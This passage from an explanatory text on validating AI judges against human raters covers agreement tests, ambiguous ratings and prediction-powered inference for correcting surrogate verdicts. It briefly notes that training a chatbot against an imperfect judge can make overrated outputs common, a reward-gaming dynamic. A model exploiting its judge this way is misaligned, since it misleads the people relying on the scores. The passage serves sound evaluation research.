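The panels also make the model's shortfall look smaller than it is, because only two of the three pairs in a panel of three include the model. If the model uses each label about as often as the nurses do, an agreement of 0.57 for the mixed panel means the model's agreement with a single nurse is about 0.555. By the same calculation, allowing the panel's disagreement to rise by 10 percent allows the model to disagree with a nurse 15 percent more than another nurse would. A hospital that plans to let the judge work alone should decide whether it can accept that 15 percent increase.

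Omar and colleagues checked whether the right models pass the test by running simulations with known correct answers. With 200 items and four possible labels, 98 percent of models passed if they made fewer errors than the people did, and about 1 percent passed if they made more. With 100 items, 88 percent of the better models passed. Binary verdicts, such as safe or unsafe, carry less information, and with them only 82 percent of the better models passed, even with 200 items.

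The test stops working when people hardly agree with each other, because the margin grows with their disagreement. A model that answered at random never passed when human agreement was above 0.1, but passed in 62 to 92 percent of runs when agreement was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues therefore advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2.

### How often models pass

Omar and colleagues tried the test on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. They used 18 models, ranging from small open ones to Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra. Not every model can process every kind of material, so this made 201 pairs of model and dataset. When prompted to reason step by step, the models passed in 71 pairs (35.3 percent). With the best of up to five prompting methods for each pair, they passed in 95 (47.3 percent).

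The higher figure is somewhat optimistic because it comes from the same items used to choose the prompt. A model exactly at the margin has at most about a 5 percent chance of passing with one prompt. If the developer tries five prompts and keeps the best result, the chance is up to 23 percent if the five results are independent, and lower if the prompts produce similar answers. A developer can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of items and testing it on another.

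Results depended mostly on the task. These are four of the datasets, with the step-by-step prompt:

| Verdicts | Human agreement | Mixed-panel agreement, lowest to highest model | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star ratings in restaurant reviews | 0.72 | 0.77–0.79 | All |
| Quality of image captions | 0.87 | 0.64–0.85 | None |
| Persuasiveness of arguments | 0.31 | 0.01–0.18 | None |
| Intensity of loneliness | 0.90 | 0.18–0.61 | None |

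Models sometimes failed to match people even where people agreed closely with each other. People agreed most on loneliness, where the models did very badly. On image captions, the best model lowered agreement by only 0.02, but this exceeded the margin, which was just 0.013 because people agreed so closely.

Passing the test means little when human raters barely agree with each other. In SOMOS, a dataset of ratings of synthetic speech, human agreement was 0.05, and all seven models passed with their best prompts. Replacing one of these raters with a model would do no harm, but the ratings themselves have little value.

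On one image dataset, Omar and colleagues could compare the test's results with correct answers. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

The choice of test also matters. Omar and colleagues ran both tests on 94 pairs of model and dataset. AltRA-Test was passed by 44 pairs and the alternative annotator test by 42, but the two gave the same result for only 68, which is moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.44) for tests meant to answer the same question. On a dataset of irony, nine models passed AltRA-Test and none passed the older test. On DICES, a set of chatbot conversations with safety ratings, four passed AltRA-Test and nine passed the older test. Nobody knows which results were correct, so a developer should choose the test in advance too.

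### When several verdicts are defensible

Both tests normally treat a person's recorded verdict as the only one that person would accept. But a nurse may think a blunt reply could reasonably be rated either safe or unsafe, and still have to tick one box. If nurses mark such replies "safe" and the judge marks them "unsafe," they will seem to disagree even if both would accept either rating. The nurses and the judge can also choose the same rating when their views of the reply differ.

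Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, show how much this can matter. They compared five AI judges on Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments with toxicity ratings. The available data combine the answers "not toxic" and "hard to say," so nobody can tell how many of the people who gave them would also have accepted "toxic." Guerdan and colleagues tried several assumptions. They counted a comment as one to remove if at least half of the raters would accept "toxic," and calculated how often each judge led to the same decision as the raters. These are the results for two of the judges:

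| Assumed share of "not toxic" or "hard to say" answers whose rater would also accept "toxic" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 10% | 66% | 26% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

The usual method, which chooses the judge that agrees most with the raters' most common answer, selects Claude in every row. Under the 30 percent assumption, that choice is 34 percent worse than Mistral Small. Mistral's results would fit a model that flags nearly every comment. If so, the raters would remove about 6 percent of the comments under one assumption and all of them under another. The recorded ratings then don't show what the target overseers want or which judge predicts them best.

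A later version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, extends the comparison to 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges selected using forced-choice ratings performed up to 31 percent worse than those selected using a method that allows for several defensible answers.

The remedy is to let people mark every answer they consider reasonable, or to add an option such as "maybe" and tell them exactly when to use it. Guerdan and colleagues prove that even if nobody makes careless mistakes, single answers cannot reveal the full range of answers people would accept unless each combination of acceptable answers has its own option. Adding the missing options can also save money, since in their simulations one rating per item with a complete set of options was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item without it.

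### What a pass leaves open

A model that passes a test against crowd raters may still predict experts poorly, as Narayanan's comparison of two panels showed. Weak annotators also make a model look good, and Calderon and colleagues warn that researchers could choose them on purpose. Anyone who reports a pass should therefore describe the annotators and how well they agreed with each other.

If only one expert is available, Calderon and colleagues suggest comparing the model with non-experts. The expert, the model and several non-experts judge the same sample of items, and the test shows whether the model predicts the expert's judgments as well as the non-experts do. This helps a hospital decide whether to give the remaining work to a model or to less qualified staff, but it doesn't show that either could replace the expert.

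A surrogate can pass for a whole group and still fail for part of it. Omar and colleagues simulated a larger and a smaller group of annotators who held different views, and models that followed only the larger group usually passed. On the DICES dataset, four models passed with panels drawn from all 123 raters. When Omar and colleagues ran the test separately in 13 groups by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three all failed among Latinx raters.

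Those failures were narrow, and chance may explain some of them. A model with a 95 percent chance of passing in each group would pass in all 13 only 51 percent of the time if the results were independent. The hospital should therefore decide in advance which groups matter and collect enough verdicts from each, instead of searching many groups for a failure.

The tests also cannot detect mistakes that both the model and the people make, so the hospital needs other evidence to know whether the replies are safe.

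Finally, a pass applies only to the model, prompt and kind of item tested. Even strong models differ a great deal. With its best prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets, while GPT-5.6 Terra passed on 8 of 17. A hospital that updates its judge or lets the chatbot answer questions about a new subject needs to test again.

The judge also needs a new test, on fresh replies, after each round of training the chatbot against it. As in Gans's example, replies that the judge badly overrates may be too rare before training to make it fail the test, but common afterward.

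## How can a few real judgments correct many surrogate ones?

A surrogate that is too inaccurate to replace the target overseer can still help a developer estimate the overseer's average judgment. If the surrogate approves too many outputs, the developer can have the overseer judge a small random sample, measure the gap between their approval rates on that sample, and subtract it from the surrogate's overall rate. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a statistical method from 2023, does this and also calculates how uncertain the result is.

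### The basic correction

Suppose a surrogate approves 80 percent of 1,000 outputs. The developer draws another 100 at random from the same source and has both the surrogate and an expert judge them. This is the calibration set:

| | Expert approves | Expert rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate approves | 67 | 15 |
| Surrogate rejects | 3 | 15 |

The surrogate approves 82 of these outputs and the expert 70, so the surrogate is 12 points too generous. PPI subtracts this from its approval rate on the large set:

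estimate = 0.80 − (0.82 − 0.70) = 0.68

However bad the surrogate is, this estimate is right on average over repeated samples, because the surrogate's average error is the same in both sets and cancels out. A bad surrogate only makes the estimate less precise. With N outputs in the large set and n in the calibration set,

variance = (variance of the surrogate's verdicts) / N + (variance of its errors) / n

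If an approval counts as 1 and a rejection as 0, the variance of the surrogate's verdicts is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Its error is +1 on 15 calibration outputs, −1 on 3 and 0 on the other 82. The variance of the errors is therefore 0.18 − 0.12² = 0.166, and

variance = 0.16 / 1,000 + 0.166 / 100 = 0.0018

The standard error is the square root of this, about 4.3 points. The expert's 100 verdicts alone give an estimate of 70 percent with a standard error of 4.6 points. Reaching 4.3 points without the surrogate would take 116 expert verdicts, so the 1,000 surrogate verdicts add as much precision as about 16 more expert verdicts.

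That gain is small because the surrogate adds only one piece of information. It approved 82 percent of the calibration set but 80 percent of the large set, which suggests that the expert happened to see a slightly better sample than usual. The surrogate's verdicts alone would have given a much smaller standard error, 1.3 points, but an estimate about 12 points too high.

### How much weight to give the surrogate

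PPI takes the two-point difference between the samples at face value, although the surrogate is often wrong. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, multiply it by a weight, λ:

estimate = expert's rate + λ × (surrogate's rate on the large set − its rate on the calibration set)

With λ = 0 the surrogate has no influence, and with λ = 1 the result is ordinary PPI. For yes-or-no verdicts, the best weight depends on how much a surrogate's approval tells us about the expert's. The expert approved 67 of the 82 outputs that the surrogate approved (82 percent) and 3 of the 18 that it rejected (17 percent). The difference is 0.65, and multiplying it by N / (N + n) gives λ = 0.59. The estimate becomes

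0.70 + 0.59 × (0.80 − 0.82) = 0.688

The standard error falls to 3.9 points, which would require 137 expert verdicts without the surrogate ones. The same surrogate verdicts now replace 37 expert verdicts instead of 16.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that in large samples this is equivalent to translating the surrogate's verdicts. Each approval counts as 0.82 of an expert approval and each rejection as 0.17. They also prove that, for yes-or-no verdicts, no other estimator in a broad class is more precise in large samples. With ratings from 1 to 5, a single weight may not be enough, because the step from 4 to 5 may mean more to the expert than the step from 2 to 3. Translating each rating separately then works better.

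Weighting matters most when the surrogate is poor. Suppose the approval rates stay the same, but the surrogate alone approves 20 calibration outputs and the expert alone approves 8. The standard error of ordinary PPI rises to 5.3 points, so the developer would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the surrogate. PPI++ lowers the surrogate's weight to 0.28 and has a standard error of 4.4 points.

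### The benefit depends on correlation

If ρ is the correlation between the surrogate's verdicts and the expert's, the number of expert verdicts that would be equally precise on their own is

effective number = n / (1 − ρ² × N / (N + n))

In the main example ρ is 0.55. For 100 expert verdicts, the formula gives:

| Correlation | With 1,000 surrogate verdicts | With unlimited surrogate verdicts |
|---|---|---|
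| 0.30 | 109 | 110 |
| 0.55 | 137 | 142 |
| 0.70 | 180 | 196 |
| 0.90 | 379 | 526 |

At 0.55, collecting more surrogate verdicts is nearly useless. Raising the correlation to 0.70 would help far more.

The noise ceiling also limits the benefit, because ρ² cannot exceed the overseer's reliability. In the study by Erosheva and colleagues, a single grant reviewer's reliability was 0.34. Even a perfect surrogate could make a set of such a reviewer's scores only as informative as a set 1 / (1 − 0.34), or about 1.5, times as large.

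Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6 for yes-or-no verdicts. In simulations, that level made human labels worth about one and a half times their number. He considers a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 not worth using. The example's ρ² of 0.30 falls between these thresholds, so whether the surrogate is worthwhile depends mainly on the cost of an expert's time.

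### Correcting with error rates

An older correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, estimates how common a condition is from an imperfect test. It uses the surrogate's sensitivity, the share of expert-approved outputs that it approves, and its specificity, the share of expert-rejected outputs that it rejects. In the example these are 67/70 = 0.957 and 15/30 = 0.50. The estimate is

(surrogate's rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = 0.30 / 0.457 = 0.656

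The standard error is about 8 points by the variance formula that Chen, Lu and colleagues give, which is much larger than the standard error from the expert's verdicts alone. The specificity comes from only 30 outputs, and dividing by 0.457 more than doubles the effect of any error in the numerator. If the surrogate had rejected 17 of those 30 outputs instead of 15, the estimate would have been 70 percent.

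The number in the denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect surrogate and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the expert's. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that the error-rate correction is less precise than ordinary PPI in large samples unless the surrogate is perfect. This is because of how the correction uses the data. An estimate that fits the approval rate and both error rates to all the verdicts together is as precise as PPI++.

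They also compared the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. The goal was to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, using a tenth of the human votes and the verdicts of GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2. The 90 percent confidence intervals had these average widths:

| Method | Width, in percentage points |
|---|---|
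| PPI++ | 27–30 |
| PPI | 35–44 |
| Error-rate correction | 76–96 |

An interval 76 points wide is useless for comparing two models. The uncorrected judges were worse in another way, because in three of the six cases their narrow intervals almost never contained the true rate. PPI++ also did poorly, because the judges apparently added nothing to the human votes. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 votes alone would have given widths of 24 to 26 points. The judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46.

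### Reusing a correction for another model

Error-rate corrections remain attractive because a developer can, in principle, measure a surrogate's error rates once and reuse them for every new model. This works only if the error rates stay the same from model to model. If they change, the correction can reverse a comparison between models, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*.

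In the earlier example of the two customer support agents, the old agent is better by two points, but the judge scores the new one higher, at 76.8 percent against 74, because it passes more of the new one's bad replies. If the developer measures the judge's error rates on the old agent and applies them to both, the corrected scores are 83.5 percent for the new agent and 80 for the old, which widens the new agent's false lead from 2.8 points to 3.5.

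Dividing by J can reverse a comparison because it enlarges any mismatch in error rates along with the real difference. Fiedler found such a reversal on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions. Two AI judges marked answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B as correct or incorrect. One judge had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's, and the other had 0.53 and 0.18. When the correction used the same error rates for both models, one comparison came out clearly negative although the true difference was positive.

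Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and checking whether the difference between models could be zero. Passing is necessary but does not prove that sharing is safe, because sensitivity and specificity can change in opposite directions and leave J the same. The check also requires human labels for every model, so sharing saves much less labeling.

### How many labels are enough?

Arawjo's free software package, evalstats, does not report corrected statistics with fewer than 15 human labels per condition, such as each prompt or model being compared. He recommends at least 30. The minimum of 15 comes partly from his simulations and partly from earlier research by Eyre and Madras, who found that PPI can do worse than human labels alone when there are very few labels. One reason is that PPI++ estimates its weight from those same few labels. evalstats makes the weight more stable and accounts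 for its uncertainty.

These minimums keep the statistics valid but don't make the estimate precise. With the surrogate from the example, the 95 percent margin of error would be about 20 points either way with 15 expert labels and about 14 points with 30. Reducing it to 5 points would take roughly 250 expert labels, or about 320 without the surrogate.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for getting more out of small sets of human labels by ruling out implausible error rates for the surrogate. The method estimates these error rates together with the result, but keeps each within a range calculated from the human labels. In the example, the surrogate approved 15 of the 30 outputs that the expert rejected, so the method would keep that rate between about 40 and 60 percent. This adds some bias but reduces random variation.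 The mean squared error was up to about 9 percent lower than with comparable methods, and up to about 30 percent lower when the method also grouped outputs by the surrogate's confidence and estimated error rates separately for each group. The gains were largest with few human labels.

Small samples can also make a surrogate look perfect. If it agrees with the expert on all 30 calibration outputs, PPI detects no errors and uses its verdicts as if they were the expert's. Yet a surrogate that disagrees with the expert on 9 percent of outputs would still agree on all 30 about 6 percent of the time. Arawjo suggests adding two invented outputs, one that the surrogate wrongly approves and one that it wrongly rejects, and disclosing this. This leaves the estimated bias at zero but keeps the uncertainty from disappearing.

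### High agreement does not make correction unnecessary

Researchers often report that an AI judge agrees well with people and then run ordinary significance tests on its scores. In Arawjo's simulations of five-point ratings, these tests were most likely to produce false findings when weighted kappa, a measure of agreement, was between 0.8 and 0.9, which many researchers would call almost perfect. With yes-or-no verdicts, a higher kappa lowered the risk, but tests on a biased judge's verdicts could still show a nonexistent difference 37 percent of the time at a kappa of 0.81.

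A likely explanation is that random errors hide a judge's bias. A slight preference for longer answers is hard to detect in the scores of an otherwise erratic judge, but in those of an otherwise accurate judge it produces a clear difference between any two systems whose answers differ in length.

Bias can also hide a real improvement. Arawjo constructed an example in which a student adds plain-writing rules to a tool that gives feedback on practice job interviews. The rules raise the true quality by 1.5 points out of 25, but they also shorten the feedback, and the judge gives longer feedback higher scores. Over 60 sessions the judge scored the new version 0.08 points lower. The student then rated 15 outputs from each version by hand. The judge agreed well with these ratings (an intraclass correlation of 0.83), so the student might have trusted its result. But the student could correct the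 judge's scores with these ratings without knowing that length was the problem. The corrected estimate was a gain of 1.43 points, with a 95 percent interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

### How many people is a simulated survey worth?

PPI needs some real answers to the question at hand. A pollster who simulates a survey may have none, only real answers to earlier questions. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, use those to decide how far to trust the simulation on a new question:

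1. Simulate many answers to each earlier question.
2. Build a confidence interval from the first k answers, widened as if there were only k/2.
3. Find the largest k at which the intervals, like those for every smaller k, still contain the real average on nearly all the earlier questions.
4. Simulate k answers to the new question and report the interval they give.

The limit on k is necessary because simulated answers cost almost nothing. With 100,000 of them, the interval would shrink almost to a point around the model's average instead of the public's.

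Huang and colleagues call k/2 the model's effective human sample size. They compare the model to the Mechanical Turk, an 18th-century chess machine with a person hidden inside. If the model had 50 real people inside and passed each query to one of them at random, asking it 10,000 times would show the average of those 50 people's answers very precisely but nothing about anyone else.

On 385 opinion questions from Pew surveys of Americans, GPT-4o's simulated answers were worth about as much as answers from 58 real people, the most of the eight models tested. On 412 school mathematics questions, no model's simulated answers were worth more than those of about 20 real pupils. The newest model tested was GPT-5 mini, so current models may do better.

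These figures are probably too high, because the experiments used a cautious formula that gives very wide intervals. At an effective size of 58, the formula gives a margin of more than 0.5 either way on an opinion scale from −1 to 1. The usual margin for 58 real people would be about 0.15, and about four people would be enough for a margin of 0.5 to 0.6. An equivalent of four people is much closer to the finding by Ivetta and colleagues that a synthetic average was less accurate than the average of two random respondents. On the mathematics questions, an effective size of 20 gives an interval that covers nearly every possible percentage. The figures are therefore better for comparing models than for deciding how many interviews a model can replace.

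The method's guarantee also holds only on average over questions like those used for calibration. It doesn't apply if a pollster calibrates on health questions and then asks about a new AI law.

### What a correction cannot repair

The correction assumes that the expert labeled a random sample. Suppose the developer takes the 100 calibration outputs from customer complaints, where the surrogate's estimate is 30 points too high instead of 12. The corrected estimate would be 50 percent instead of 68, and labeling more complaints would only make the wrong figure look more certain. For the same reason, Arawjo warns developers not to adjust the judge's prompt after looking at the calibration set. The adjusted judge would do better on those outputs than on the rest, so the correction would be too small.

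Unequal sampling is acceptable if the developer knows the probabilities. Sites that rank models often choose the next comparison based on earlier votes, for example to separate two close rivals. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adapts PPI to this by weighting each vote by one divided by the probability of choosing that pair. A vote on a pair with a 10 percent chance counts five times as much as a vote on a pair with a 50 percent chance. In synthetic tests, the method cut evaluation costs by up to 53 percent at the same precision. A better AI judge reduces the random sampling the method needs, but Sargent and colleagues prove that some is always needed unless the judge is perfect.

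The calibration labels must also come from the target overseer. If crowd raters had judged the 100 outputs and approved 85, the correction would have raised the estimate from 80 to 83 percent. That would have been a sound estimate of the crowd's approval rate, but further from the expert's than the uncorrected estimate was.

Even a perfect estimate of the average does not correct individual verdicts. In the example, the expert would reject about 18 percent of the outputs that the surrogate approves, and the correction does not identify which ones. A hospital could use the correction to monitor how many of a chatbot's replies its nurses would approve, but not to decide whether to send a particular reply. Subgroups may also have too few real judgments for a separate correction. If a tenth of the outputs are in Spanish, a random calibration set of 100 contains only about ten of them.

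Finally, a correction can become outdated. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) explains that reweighting old labels can help only if the calibration set already covered the kinds of outputs now being produced and the expert still judges each kind as before. For instance, if long replies grow from 10 to 40 percent of the total, the developer can give each labeled long reply a weight of four and each short one a weight of two thirds.

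Training the chatbot against the surrogate can violate both conditions by making rare, overrated outputs common. Suppose the surrogate approves 95 percent of outputs after training. Subtracting the old 12-point correction gives 83 percent, which looks like a gain of 15 points, even if the expert would now approve fewer outputs than before. To measure the real change, the developer has to draw a new random sample and ask the expert to judge it.
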